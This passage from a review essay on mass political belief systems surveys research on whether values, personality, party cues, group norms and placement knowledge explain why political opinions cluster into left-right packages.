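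In 1987 Hurwitz and Peffley applied this approach to foreign policy. Their model put core values about the international community at the top, such as whether war can be moral. These values shaped postures, or broad beliefs about how the government should act abroad, for instance by relying on military strength rather than negotiation. Postures in turn shaped preferences on particular policies, such as defense spending. Earlier researchers had described the public's foreign policy views as random, partly because the views did not line up by party, class or liberal-conservative ideology. A hierarchy can explain how these views might still be orderly, but only within foreign policy. Opinions from different fields will correlate only if the postures above them share a value, and the absence of a liberal-conservative pattern suggests that foreign policy postures had little in common with domestic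 ones.

Neither Feldman nor Hurwitz and Peffley could show that general beliefs influence specific opinions. Feldman acknowledged that people's positions on issues might instead shape their values, and that there was no obvious way to check this with the pilot data.

### The need for security

Values might in turn reflect psychological needs. Jost, Glaser and colleagues (2003) argued in *Political Conservatism as Motivated Social Cognition* that people adopt conservative beliefs partly because those beliefs satisfy needs to reduce uncertainty and manage threat. Malka and Soto (2015), in *Rigidity of the Economic Right?*, describe these as needs for security and certainty. People with strong needs of this kind tend to dislike ambiguity, conform to social norms, react sharply to threats and want order.

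Someone who craves stability might understandably defend traditional morality. The theory's more ambitious claim is that they will also favor free markets and oppose redistribution, because redistribution would disturb the existing economic hierarchy. If so, a single disposition would explain much of the left-right package. But free markets also close factories and put people out of work, which gives someone who craves stability an obvious reason to want unemployment benefits. The theory depends on these people caring more about preserving the hierarchy than about their own protection within it.

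Malka and Soto found that studies consistently link strong needs for security with traditional social views and with calling oneself right-wing. On economic policy, the theory fits politicians and activists well but ordinary citizens poorly: some studies link these needs with right-wing economic views, some with left-wing ones, and others find no relationship. Malka, Soto and two colleagues analyzed data on more than 70,000 people in 51 nations and found that those with strong needs for security were more conservative on cultural questions but leaned slightly left on economic ones.

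The kind of threat also matters. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, analyzed answers from 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories. People who felt economically threatened tended to be more left-wing on economic policy, while people who felt threatened by violence tended to be more right-wing on cultural issues. There were exceptions, and the relationships varied between countries. Few of the 26 national characteristics they examined could explain this variation. Brandt and colleagues also note that about three-quarters of the data in an earlier meta-analysis of threat and right-wing beliefs came from the United States. A theory tested mostly on Americans may describe how opinions combine in the United States rather than among people in general.

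### Ninety-nine nations

If one disposition produced both cultural and economic conservatism, the two should go together in most countries. The largest test of this draws on World Values Survey interviews with about 326,000 people, in 229 national samples collected from 99 nations between 1989 and 2014.

The researchers measured three cultural attitudes: views on sexual morality (abortion and homosexuality), immigration, and women's role in the workforce. They also measured two economic attitudes: views on social welfare (income inequality and the government's responsibility to provide for people) and on private or government ownership of business. For each of the six pairs of a cultural and an economic attitude, the average correlation within nations was small and negative. Depending on the pair, the correlation between cultural and economic conservatism was positive and statistically significant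 in 7 to 21 percent of nations, and negative in 34 to 58 percent.

The researchers then pooled the data across nations and controlled for sex, age, education and income. They scored every attitude from 0 (most left-wing) to 1 (most right-wing). The table gives the difference in economic conservatism between people at the two ends of each cultural scale, with 95 percent intervals.

| Cultural attitude | Social welfare | Business ownership |
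|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality | −0.009 (−0.024 to 0.006) | −0.024 (−0.043 to −0.005) |
| Immigration | −0.022 (−0.037 to −0.006) | −0.057 (−0.075 to −0.039) |
| Women's role | 0.001 (−0.005 to 0.007) | −0.015 (−0.022 to −0.008) |

Even the largest figure is small, since people most opposed to immigration were further left on business ownership than people most in favor of it by less than 6 percent of the scale. For an average person, cultural and economic views are more accurately described as nearly unrelated than as opposed. Measurement error probably accounts for some of this weakness, since the two questions in the welfare measure correlated at only .22, but it would not turn a worldwide positive relationship into a negative one.

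The researchers call the negative pattern "protection versus freedom." People at one end want traditional norms and an active government, so they favor protection in both culture and the economy. People at the other end want to be left alone in both. A left-right scale puts each group in the middle or splits its opinions between the two sides.

The pattern was strongest in formerly communist countries, where each of the six pairs correlated negatively in 52 to 84 percent of nations and positively in at most 7 percent. People in those countries who valued order and stability had grown up with state ownership, so an economically left-wing view was also the traditional one. In other countries, significant negative correlations were still clearly more common than positive ones for the four pairs that involved immigration or women's role, so the formerly communist countries do not account for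 the whole result.

The left-right package appeared mainly among people interested in politics who lived in countries that were developed or had relatively liberal attitudes to sexual morality. Even among them, the relationship was flat or only slightly positive. People who paid little attention to politics tended toward the protection-freedom pattern wherever they lived. This is difficult to explain if personality produces the left-right package directly, since a disposition should affect people's views whether or not they follow politics.

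Two waves of the survey, from 2005 to 2014, also measured needs for security and certainty by asking people how much they valued tradition, security and conformity compared with independence and excitement. In both waves, people with stronger needs were more right-wing on every cultural measure and more left-wing on every economic one. The same was true of people with less education and people with lower incomes. The cultural result is less informative than it looks, because valuing tradition is already close to a conservative opinion about culture. The economic result doesn't have this problem, and it contradicts the theory that these needs make people conservative on both cultural and economic issues.

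So personality may well create a package, but in much of the world that package joins cultural conservatism to economic protection rather than to free markets. Malka and Soto explain the difference with a model of two opposing influences. The need for security draws people toward economic protection. But those who follow politics keep hearing that cultural traditionalists belong on the right and that the right favors free markets. Once they think of themselves as conservatives, they adopt the economic views associated with that label. Malka and Soto cite an experiment by Johnston and Wronski (2013) that fits this account. Americans with strong needs for security favored conservative cultural policies whether or not the policies carried a party label, but they were more likely to favor right-wing economic policies when the experimenters presented these as Republican positions. On this account,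 party cues are a large part of why cultural and economic conservatism go together.

### Which comes first?

All this assumes that people's answers about their values and personality describe something that predates their politics. But their politics may shape those answers. A woman who joins a party for its foreign policy may gradually come to describe herself as the kind of person who belongs in it, and then say in a survey that she has always cared about self-reliance.

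Researchers can investigate this with a panel, which interviews the same people more than once. They check whether people who held a value equally strongly in the first interview but belonged to different parties had moved apart on that value by the second. They also check whether people who belonged to the same party but held different values had moved apart in their party loyalty.

*Party Identification and Core Political Values* (Goren, 2005) used interviews with Americans in 1992, 1994 and 1996 to test whether party identification influences values or values influence party identification. Party identification was more stable than any of the four values in the study. It influenced later support for equal opportunity, limited government and moral tolerance, but not for traditional family values, and none of the three values it influenced affected it in return. This is a serious problem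 for the claim that political packages are based on values, because the values changed more than the party loyalty they were supposed to explain. Values might still connect some positions, since a party might persuade its supporters to value limited government, and they might then reason from that value to positions on which the party has said nothing.

*Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019) asks a similar question about moral foundations theory. According to the theory, liberals and conservatives disagree because they differ in their moral intuitions: liberals care mostly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also care a good deal about loyalty, authority and purity. The paper reports consistent evidence, from two panel studies and one nationally representative survey, that people's ideology predicted their moral intuitions, the reverse of the order the theory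 assumes. As with the panel estimates of spillover, an outside influence could have changed people's ideology first and their moral intuitions later.

*Reconsidering the Link Between Self-Reported Personality Traits and Political Preferences* (Bakker, Lelkes and Malka, 2021) largely avoids that difficulty with an experiment. The researchers recorded people's political preferences and surveyed the same people again later. In the second survey, a randomly chosen group saw a subtle reminder of politics before answering questions about their personality. The reminder brought their descriptions of themselves closer to the political preferences they had reported earlier. Personality doesn't change within minutes, so the reminder must have changed how people saw or presented themselves. Surveys that ask about politics and personality together will therefore tend to exaggerate the connection. The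 paper's panel analyses in three countries still suggested that traits and political preferences influence each other.

### The case for values

The best recent defense of values also relies on panels. *The Impact of Values on Issue Stances* (Vishwanath 2025) uses six American panel surveys conducted between 1992 and 2020 to study traditionalist and egalitarian values. One worry about earlier research was that a person's upbringing might produce both her values and her opinions. In Vishwanath's example, a woman opposes abortion because her parents taught her to, not because of her traditional values. Following the same person over time helps because her upbringing stays the same while her opinions change. Vishwanath found that values changed individual voters' opinions, with effects at least as large as those of party or ideology.

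Vishwanath also looked at issues that were new to public debate, such as welfare reform in the 1990s and transgender policies in the 2010s. This is a useful test because few people could have chosen their values to match an opinion on a question that had barely come up. Values helped to shape opinions on these issues too.

Vishwanath's and Goren's results can be reconciled. Goren asked whether values or party identification came first, while Vishwanath asked whether values influence opinions on issues. Party could shape values, which could then shape opinions. Traditional family values, the one value that party identification did not influence in Goren's analysis, are also close to the traditionalism that Vishwanath studied. They are therefore a more plausible independent source of political opinions than equality is. In 2011, Highton and Kam used a panel that followed Americans over several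 decades and found that whether party identification shaped opinions on issues or the reverse appeared to depend on the political context.

Another defense is to start from values that are less political. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a set of basic values that apply to all of life, two of which concern how people relate to society. Self-transcendence is concern for the welfare of others, including people unlike oneself, and conservation is the desire for safety, order and established customs. *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?* (Dias, 2025) reviews research in which these values appear by about age 11, before most people learn much about politics, and change little in adulthood. A party would therefore find them harder to instill than support for limited government. But Bakker, Lelkes and Malka's experiment is still a reason for caution, because researchers measure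 basic values by asking people to describe themselves.

### Do values keep opinions in place?

Converse took unstable opinions as a sign that no deeper value was holding them in place. If he was right, an opinion that agrees with a person's values should last longer than one that does not. Dias tested this with panels of 21,243 Germans, interviewed up to 20 times between 2017 and 2021, and 1,321 Dutch people, interviewed up to 10 times between 2013 and 2023.

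Dias called an opinion principled if it was on the side that earlier research associates with the person's values. For example, a Dutch participant who scored high on self-transcendence had a principled opinion if they wanted it to be easier to get asylum, and an unprincipled one if they disagreed. In the German panel, people repeated exactly the same answer in the next interview for 54.1 percent of principled opinions and 51.2 percent of unprincipled ones. A more forgiving measure counted an opinion as stable if the person stayed on the same side of the issue, and in the Dutch panel 84.4 percent of principled opinions met it, compared with 70.7 percent of unprincipled ones.

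Agreeing with one's party made much more difference than having a principled opinion. Among Germans with unprincipled opinions, those who agreed with their party were 25.8 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side than those who disagreed with it. Among those with principled opinions, the gap was 21.5 points. Principled opinions were only 6.6 points more likely to last than unprincipled ones among people who disagreed with their party, and 2.3 points more likely among those who agreed with it. The pattern was similar among the most educated participants, those most interested in politics, and those to whom the value was especially important.

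Dias reads this as a sign that people imitate their parties. That may be right, but part of the gap could come from respondents' mistakes. Dias defined a party's position as the one most of its supporters held. If 80 percent of a party's supporters favor a policy, a supporter who marks "disagree" is fairly likely to have misread the question or ticked the wrong box, and to give the majority answer in the next interview. Such mistakes make disagreement with one's party look unstable even if nobody is imitating their party. They would also make opinions that conflict with a person's values look unstable, but less so, because values predict opinions less accurately.

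Dias acknowledges that a principled opinion might change because the facts do, even if the value behind it stays the same. A German who values security might support more defense spending one year and oppose it a few years later, once the army has plenty of money or a rival has begun to match the increase. The result is therefore better evidence against using stability to identify principled opinions than against the influence of values. In a second working paper, Dias finds that people with different levels of education and political interest associate opinions with the same values, so the connection does not seem to be limited to the well informed.

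### Within a field and between fields

Researchers have often needed a different set of values to explain opinions in each area of politics. *A Unified Theory of Value-Based Reasoning and U.S. Public Opinion* (Goren, Schoen and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier findings that beliefs about equality and self-reliance guide opinions on welfare and taxes, beliefs about tradition and religion guide opinions on abortion and gay rights, and beliefs about war and patriotism guide opinions on foreign policy. Each set can explain why opinions within its own area go together, but not why someone's view of abortion should predict their view of taxes.

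Goren and colleagues argue that self-transcendence and conservation can do better, because these two values guide opinions in every major area. The studies that Dias reviews give this some support. People high in self-transcendence tend to favor redistribution, racial equality and immigration, while people high in conservation tend to favor strict crime policies and oppose both immigration and gay marriage. Self-transcendence could therefore connect people's views on economics and immigration. Yet in the 99 nations, opponents of immigration leaned slightly to the left on economics, the opposite of what this connection would produce. Any effect of self-transcendence was evidently weaker than the effect of other factors, such as low income, that make people want both closed borders and government help.

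In the same survey, opinions correlated much more strongly within a field than across fields. Attitudes to abortion and homosexuality correlated at an average of .41 within national samples. Neither opinion entails the other, but a general commitment to traditional morality may explain why they go together. It could also explain why people who hold it disapprove of mothers going out to work. It gives them no reason to want less government ownership of industry, and across the 99 nations, people with traditional views on sexual morality were, if anything, slightly less likely to want that.

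## Do people learn which positions go together?

Logic and values seem to organize opinions within one field better than they connect opinions in different fields. Converse thought the most important source of constraint was social, meaning that people learn which positions go together and adopt those of their own side. If he was right, people who know what each side stands for should have more stable and better connected opinions than people who don't. For decades researchers could not test this properly because they disagreed about whether most answers to policy questions expressed an opinion at all.

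### Missing opinions or noisy answers

Converse compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people's answers changed so much between interviews that he doubted they had an opinion to report. He concluded that a large share of the public was choosing answers more or less at random.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen estimated how much measurement error vague questions produced, and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency in people's answers to it. For example, a man might think the government should find work for some of the unemployed, but not all of them. Asked whether it should see that everyone who wants work can find it, he may agree one year and disagree two years later without changing his mind, because his view lies between the available answers. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden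 and James Snyder supported Achen's explanation by averaging people's answers to many questions on the same subject. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, and the averages were much more stable than single answers.

The dispute matters for packages as well as for stability, since measurement error also weakens the correlations between questions. There is a standard correction:

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of question A × reliability of question B)

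Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people, so with a reliability of .5, half the variation is noise. Among Converse's voters, opinions on different domestic issues correlated at .23 on average. If every question had a reliability of .5, the corrected figure would be .23 ÷ √(.5 × .5) = .46, which would close most of the gap with the .53 he found among candidates for Congress. But candidates' answers also contain errors, and with reliabilities of .8, their figure would rise to .66. The calculation is only an illustration, because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations and Converse used a coefficient for ranked answers. The formula also assumes that a person's error on one question is unrelated to their error on the other.

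The more serious difficulty is estimating the reliabilities. The simplest method is to ask the same people the same question again. If nobody's real opinion has changed, the correlation between their first and second answers equals the question's reliability. But this method assumes that unstable answers are noisy reports of stable opinions, which is what researchers were disputing.

Two very different publics could produce the same survey correlations. In the first, everyone has fixed opinions on two issues, these opinions correlate at .46, and half the variation in answers to each question is noise. In the second, half the people have fixed opinions that correlate at .46 and report them perfectly, while the other half pick new answers at random each time. In both, answers to the same question correlate at .5 from one interview to the next, and answers to the two different questions correlate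 at .23. The formula therefore gives .46 for both publics, but in the second this describes only half the people, because the rest have no opinions to correlate.

To test whether unstable answers come from vague questions or missing opinions, researchers compared people who knew a lot about politics with people who knew little. Vague questions should confuse everyone, but missing opinions should be more common among people who ignore politics. Achen found little difference between the two groups, as did Ansolabehere's team, while other researchers found differences that were mostly modest. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* (Freeze and Montgomery, 2015) used a statistical model to analyze panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, and found a surprising degree of stability at all levels of political sophistication.

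There was also evidence on Converse's side. Elites answer identical questions much more consistently than the public does. And one question about party identification produces answers as stable as the average of 25 policy questions, which would be odd if survey questions were noisy by nature. (The party question may simply be easier to understand.)

### A different kind of knowledge

Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (2019), argued that these comparisons had used the wrong kind of knowledge. Tests of general political knowledge mostly cover facts that someone can know without knowing which party wants higher taxes on the rich. They thought stability should depend instead on placement knowledge, which is knowing which party holds which position.

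Few surveys ask what people know about which positions go together. Freeder and colleagues needed panels in which people placed themselves and the candidates or parties on the same policy scales in more than one interview. They found American panels from 1972–76 and 1992–96, another from the 1976 presidential campaign, and British panels from 1992–97 and 1997–2001. They also ran their own American panel from December 2015 to March 2016.

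To pass on an issue, a person had to place the more liberal candidate or party anywhere to the left of the more conservative one in both the first and the last interview. People who put both at the same point, or who said they didn't know where one of them stood, failed. Someone who guessed the order at random would have a 50% chance of passing in each interview and a 25% chance of passing in both.

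The 1972–76 panel covered four economic issues: taxes on the rich, government-guaranteed jobs, government health insurance, and aid to Black Americans and other minorities. Freeder and colleagues combined each person's answers into one liberal-to-conservative score for each year and checked how well the 1972 score predicted the 1976 score. They did the same with other panels. The table shows the correlations between people's first and last scores.

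| Issues on which a person placed both sides correctly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation over time, 1972–76 | .36 | .55 | .54 | .79 | .88 |
| Share of the 1972–76 panel | 35% | 25% | 13% | 20% | 8% |
| Correlation over time, average of six four-issue scales | .34 | .44 | .52 | .67 | .82 |
| Share of people, average of the six | 25% | 15% | 16% | 19% | 27% |

General knowledge made much less difference. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation was .57 among the fifth of people who knew least about politics and .67 among the fifth who knew most. Vague wording cannot fully explain the instability, because some people had very stable scores on the same four questions while others had erratic ones. But a researcher who compared people only by general knowledge would have concluded, as Achen did, that nearly everyone was about equally unstable and that the questions were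 to blame.

The .88 comes from only a few dozen people, 8 percent of a small panel. The averages are more trustworthy, though three of the six scales cover overlapping periods of the same British panel, so they aren't independent. In the panel from the 1976 campaign, even people who never placed the candidates correctly had a correlation of .68, probably because the interviews were only a few months apart and opinions had less time to change.

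### Stable opinions and connected opinions

Freeder and colleagues concluded that most of the instability was in the opinions themselves. One of their reasons was that averaging several questions should already have removed much of the noise. Adding questions to a scale made scores more stable among people with placement knowledge, but hardly at all among people without it.

This argument has a weakness, because averaging removes noise only when the opinions being averaged have something in common. In the 1972–76 panel, a single question correlated with itself at .43 over the four years, and the average of four questions correlated at .61. If all four questions had measured one unchanging attitude, their average would have correlated at about .75. If they had measured four unrelated opinions, the correlation would have stayed at .43, because averaging would have shrunk the real differences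 between people as much as it shrank the noise.

So a person could hold four firm but unrelated opinions and still look unstable on the combined scale. Freeder and colleagues similarly note that people with little placement knowledge often give strong answers that are liberal on one issue and conservative on another, so their average looks moderate. The gap between .34 and .82 therefore reflects two differences. People who know which positions go together seem to hold each opinion more firmly, and their opinions fit together better. The second difference is weaker evidence against measurement error than Freeder and colleagues suggest, but we would expect it if people learn positions as packages.

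Looking at single questions avoids the problem. On all 38 issue questions, people who placed the two sides correctly gave more stable answers than people who did not, though the size of the gap varied a lot. Freeder and colleagues also used 48 questions to compare each person's stability across issues. On average, people stayed on the same side of an issue 61 percent of the time. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to do so on an issue where they knew the positions than on one where they did not. Age, education and general attentiveness can't explain this difference, because they are the same for both issues. The difference is much smaller than the gap between the two ends of the table.

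### Agreeing with one's own side

People who knew the parties' positions had stable opinions mainly when they also agreed with their own side. When Freeder and colleagues counted only people who knew the positions, agreed with their own party or candidate in the first interview and kept the same allegiance, the advantage in stability doubled to about 24 points. Among people who knew the positions but disagreed with their side, opinions fluctuated widely on most issues but were stable on issues such as abortion, marijuana, women's rights and busing children to desegregate schools.

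Misread questions, as in Dias's panels, may explain part of this difference. But misreading probably wouldn't make dissent look so much less stable on economic policy than on abortion unless people also find the abortion question easier to read.

Freeder and colleagues used these results to estimate how many people have stable opinions. Depending on the panel, roughly 25 to 50 percent of Americans had enough placement knowledge to belong to a group whose scores correlated at .70 or more over time. Only 70 to 80 percent of people who know the positions on an issue agree with their party about it, which lowers the estimate to about 20 to 40 percent. In Britain, the share with enough knowledge fell from around 60 percent in the mid-1990s to about 40 percent by the end of the decade, as the differences between the parties narrowed.

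These figures depend on the chosen threshold and the quality of the knowledge test. Freeder and colleagues thought their figures probably overestimated placement knowledge. Turney (2021), in *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, later tested a different way of asking and found that the usual American questions probably underestimate this knowledge among less educated people. Turney also found that placement knowledge had spread a good deal since the 1970s and that Americans' belief systems had become better organized, probably because party leaders had moved further apart. This fits the growing left-right alignment that Hare found.

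### Which comes first?

None of this shows that placement knowledge causes stable opinions. Freeder and colleagues explicitly take no position on the direction of causation, and they describe several ways the two could become correlated.

One explanation is that people follow their party. A woman who already votes for a party learns where it stands on defense spending and adopts that position because she trusts the party or wants to fit in with its supporters. She might adopt it only for the length of the interview, since her party's position is a convenient answer to a question she has never considered. Another possibility is that she accepts arguments from her own side and ignores the rest, so that over time she has only one side's arguments to draw on. The order could also be reversed. She may have cared about defense spending for years, found out where the parties stood because she cared,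 and chosen between them accordingly.

The way surveys are designed could also produce this pattern. They usually ask for a person's own view first and the parties' views afterward. Someone with no opinion might pick an answer at random, assume that their party agrees, and by luck give the same answers in the next interview. They would then appear to know the parties' positions, hold stable opinions and be loyal to their party. To check this, Freeder and colleagues used the British panel to measure placement knowledge and opinion stability in different interviews, and found the same pattern.

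It is plausible that people choose a party because of their position on one issue, perhaps two, but this poorly explains how they come to hold a whole package of positions. A voter who chooses a party because of abortion also gets its positions on taxes, guns and immigration, but choosing the party doesn't itself make her agree with them. If she ends up agreeing, something else must have happened after she chose. Freeder and colleagues mention the possibility that people pick a party on the one issue they care about and follow it on most of the others.

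The best way to establish the order is to interview the same people before and after they learn a position. *Follow the Leader?* (Lenz 2012) does this with panel surveys that happened to span a period when politicians or the news media suddenly paid attention to an issue. After such a period, people's opinions on the issue usually match their votes more closely. This could happen because voters switch to the candidate who shares their opinion, or because they adopt the opinion of the candidate they already prefer.

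In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. Lenz found that voters who learned the candidates' positions tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already favored, and he found little sign of voters switching candidates to match their opinion. Other cases gave similar results.

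This is much better evidence that voters follow their candidates than any correlation between knowledge and stability, because the preference for the candidate came first, then the knowledge, and then the opinion. But issues that suddenly become prominent are often ones voters had thought little about, so they had little to give up. Someone with a firm view of abortion may behave differently, as the steady dissenters in Freeder and colleagues' panels did. A voter who learns Bush's position from a speech also hears his argument for it, so she may have adopted the position because he persuaded her, not because she already preferred him.

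### What a good liberal is supposed to believe

A person can know what her side expects and still disagree with it. Surveys that ask only for people's own opinions cannot distinguish her from someone who doesn't know what her side expects, since both will give answers that don't match their side's positions. Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022), in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, separated the two by asking 497 American liberals and 464 conservatives about 16 issues. Participants rated how much they supported each position and, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much they thought fellow liberals or fellow conservatives would approve if they voted for a candidate who supported it.

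The second set measures a norm, which is a shared belief about what members of a group ought to think. To discourage people from repeating their own views, the researchers offered about half of them $2 if their answer on one randomly chosen issue matched the most common answer in their group. A liberal who privately favored the death penalty could earn money by correctly guessing that other liberals would disapprove.

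People agreed on most of the norms, with a few exceptions. Conservatives had no majority view about whether other conservatives would approve of more spending on health care or child care, and liberals had none about whether other liberals would approve of legalizing prostitution. Both groups expected their peers to approve of spending more on education and on fighting crime. A researcher who assumes that every issue has a liberal side and a conservative side will therefore misclassify some people as confused when their group has no clear norm to follow.

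Beliefs about the norms were also more orderly than people's own opinions, so people knew which positions go together better than their own opinions reflected. A single left-right dimension accounted for 52 percent of the variation in what people thought their group expected, but only 37 percent of the variation in what they supported.

Ninety-six percent of liberals and 98 percent of conservatives departed from their group's norms on at least one issue. Groenendyk and colleagues classified a departure as knowing if the person had correctly identified the norm. By this measure, 37 percent of the average liberal's departures and 39 percent of the average conservative's were knowing. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because people who don't know whether their group approves or disapproves will still often guess right. But lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of the knowing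 departures.

People who identified more strongly as liberals or conservatives departed from the norms less. The strongest identifiers held the expected position 35 percentage points more often than the weakest. Only 5 of these points came from knowing the norms better, and the other 30 came from disagreeing less often with norms they knew. This comparison cannot show whether identifying with the group led people to agree with its norms or the reverse.

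In an experiment in the same study, researchers randomly varied the order of the questions, so that half the people thought about their group's norms before giving their own opinions and half afterward. They measured the distance between each person's opinions and the norms as that person saw them. Thinking about the norms first reduced the average distance by 0.28 points among liberals and 0.22 among conservatives on a scale from 0 to 10, or by 29 and 23 percent of a standard deviation.

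The questions only reminded people of what they already believed about their group, without giving them new information or arguments as an op-ed or a campaign speech would. Groenendyk and colleagues compare their design to McGuire's experiment with syllogisms, except that their reminder made answers more conformist rather than more logical. Coppock and Green's reminder about inconsistent answers may have worked partly in the same way.

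If people were simply repeating a number they had just given, whatever it referred to, the order of the questions should also have mattered for people who called themselves neither liberal nor conservative. The researchers asked these people about the norms of one group or the other, and the distance fell by only 0.08 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the approval scale with five specific policies on gay rights and five on immigration. Thinking about the group first made liberals about 10 percent less likely, on both issues, to choose a policy that differed from what they believed most liberals favored. Among conservatives, the reduction was 16 percent on immigration and 10 percent on gay rights, though the latter could be due to chance.

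A shift of a quarter of a point will not turn many opponents of a policy into supporters, and it may have lasted no longer than the survey. But the experiment measured the effect of a reminder, not the total effect of norms. People in the other half of the sample, who got the questions in a different order, had also spent their lives hearing what liberals and conservatives are supposed to think. The experiment therefore shows that pressure to conform produces some constraint, but not how much of the existing constraint it produced.

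### Groups other than parties

People can also learn which positions go together from groups other than political parties. Many of the voters in Converse's 1956 interviews thought about politics in terms of such groups. A factory worker might not have known which party supported a labor law, but could easily have known that unions supported it and business owners opposed it. If he liked unions, that was enough for him to take a position, and he could judge the next issue the same way.

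Elder and O'Brian (2022), in *Social Groups as the Source of Political Belief Systems*, compared what Americans knew about social groups' positions with what they knew about the parties' positions. On policies that affect particular groups, most Americans knew which groups were for and against, often better than they knew where Democrats and Republicans stood. People who knew the groups' positions were more likely to keep the same opinion over time and to hold consistently liberal or conservative opinions across issues.

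In the twentieth century, knowing where groups stood predicted stable and connected opinions about as well as knowing where the parties stood. In recent decades, as people have become more attached to their parties, knowing where the parties stand has become the better predictor.

This helps explain why, in Freeder and colleagues' results, some people who could not place the parties on busing still had fairly stable opinions about it. The issue was so plainly about Black and white Americans that they did not need a party to tell them which side they were on. This also means that a test of party knowledge will miss some people who learned which positions go together from other sources, especially in older surveys, when the parties were less distinct.

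Elder and O'Brian face the same question about causation as Freeder and colleagues. Someone who feels strongly about a policy will probably find out who else supports it. Shared interests could also explain the pattern, as with Converse's lower clergy. A union member may support both a higher minimum wage and limits on imports because both would raise his pay, and know the union's positions only because he is a member.

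### Labels or reasons?

The main objection is that people who know the labels may also know the reasons, and a placement test measures only the labels. Someone who has thought hard about economic policy will almost certainly know that Republicans want lower taxes than Democrats do. If her opinions are stable and fit together, her thinking may be the cause, and her placement knowledge may only be a sign of it.

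Freeder and colleagues' controls deal with some versions of this objection. When they considered both kinds of knowledge together, each additional correct placement raised the chance of staying on the same side of a multi-issue scale by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for each additional correct answer on the general knowledge test. But a quiz on political facts doesn't measure whether anyone understands the case for a policy. And although comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of being thoughtful in general, it doesn't remove the effect of having thought about taxes but not defense.

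Their best evidence is that, on most issues, people who knew the positions but disagreed with their own side had unstable opinions. Someone who understands an issue should have a stable opinion about it whether or not their party agrees, so this is a real difficulty for the view that expertise explains everything. It is less decisive than it looks, though, because people who know the reasons for a policy may have chosen their party because of them, or been persuaded by their party's arguments. Either way, they would agree with their party. The dissenters would then include a disproportionate number of people who know only the labels, and their instability would tell us little about people who know the reasons.

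The norms experiment separates the effect of labels from the effect of reasons more cleanly, because who thought about the norms first was decided at random and nobody learned a new reason. The labels had some effect of their own. But asking a conservative whether other conservatives would approve of restricting immigration may remind her why they would. The effect was also small, so reasons may matter a good deal too.

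Even good reasons may support each opinion separately without connecting them. A well-informed Democrat's arguments for gun control and for a higher minimum wage would explain why she keeps both opinions, but not why people who accept one argument so often accept the other. Coppock and Green's elite sample comes closest to testing whether such reasons overlap, but its result was too imprecise to tell.

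New issues would offer a better test, because people who know only the labels cannot place an issue until the parties have taken positions on it. Researchers could ask about an issue before and after that happens, and could do the same with AI risk camps if they gave their members a placement test. If well-informed people's answers fit their other positions before the parties take a stance, those answers did not come from the party. Vishwanath's finding about issues new to public debate suggests that this happens, but Lenz's voters adopted their candidate's position only after learning what it was.

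## Who puts the packages together, and could they have been different?

If most people learn which positions go together from a party or group, somebody must have put those positions together first. Converse called this an "act of creative synthesis" and thought very few people ever do it.

The few people who put the packages together seem to have a lot of freedom. The Shakers and the Amish both lived austerely, but the Shakers loved inventions and the Amish distrusted machinery. A preacher could defend the Shaker view by arguing that machines leave more time for prayer, or the Amish view by arguing that machines are worldly.

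The American temperance movement, a middle-class campaign against alcohol, is a better example because the same cause changed allies. When Converse wrote in 1964, it seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right. About eighty years earlier, it had important alliances with the urban left, and its supporters justified those alliances equally well from temperance doctrine. Perhaps both were possible because a reformer can blame drunkenness either on the drinker's weak morals or on saloon owners who live off workers' wages.

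### Writers and parties

The political scientist Hans Noel looked for the people who put the packages together among those who write about politics. Noel (2014), in *Political Ideologies and Political Parties in America*, argues that liberalism and conservatism took shape outside the parties and then remade them. *Into the Intro* (2014), an extract from the book, gives two examples, Herbert Croly and William F. Buckley. In 1909 Croly argued that a strong central government could help the disadvantaged, when many supporters of farmers and workers thought government intervention usually helped business owners. In 1951 Buckley accused Yale's professors of undermining both the free market and religious faith. Neither party fully accepted these arguments at the time, but Croly's is now central to the Democrats and Buckley's to the Republicans.

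Two examples could be chosen to fit almost any theory, so Noel also measured what writers in general thought. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2011), researchers collected opinion articles at 20-year intervals from 1910 to 1990, from publications as different as *The Nation* and *The Wall Street Journal*. For each article they recorded the author, the publication, the issues discussed and whether the author was for or against. Noel's earlier article, *Listening to the Coalition Merchants* (2011), used pieces going back to 1830.

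Noel then placed the writers on a scale with a method like the one used to score exams. As he explains in the chapter *Ideology Reshaping Party*, taking the conservative side of an issue is treated like answering a test question correctly. The usual form of such a model is:

probability of taking the conservative side = F[a × (x − b)]

x is the writer's position on the scale, and b is the position at which a writer is equally likely to take either side. a measures how sharply the issue separates writers at the two ends of the scale, and F converts the result into a probability. If a is near zero, a writer's position doesn't help predict their opinion on that issue. Researchers estimate x, a and b from the pattern of opinions, so they don't have to decide beforehand which issues belong together.

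In 1910, a single scale described the writers' disagreements poorly. It mostly reflected their views on economics and was unrelated to their views on race. By 1950, a single scale fit much better, and it reflected race as much as economics. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal had already analyzed votes in Congress in a similar way, so Noel could compare when the change happened among writers and in Congress. The table shows how positions on race and economics were related.

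| | Opinion writers | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Unrelated | Economic conservatives more sympathetic to Black Americans |
| 1930 | Largely unrelated | Old link breaking down (1921–1937) |
| 1950 | Economic liberals more sympathetic to Black Americans | Largely unrelated |
| 1970 and after | Same as in 1950 | Moving to the writers' 1950 pattern |

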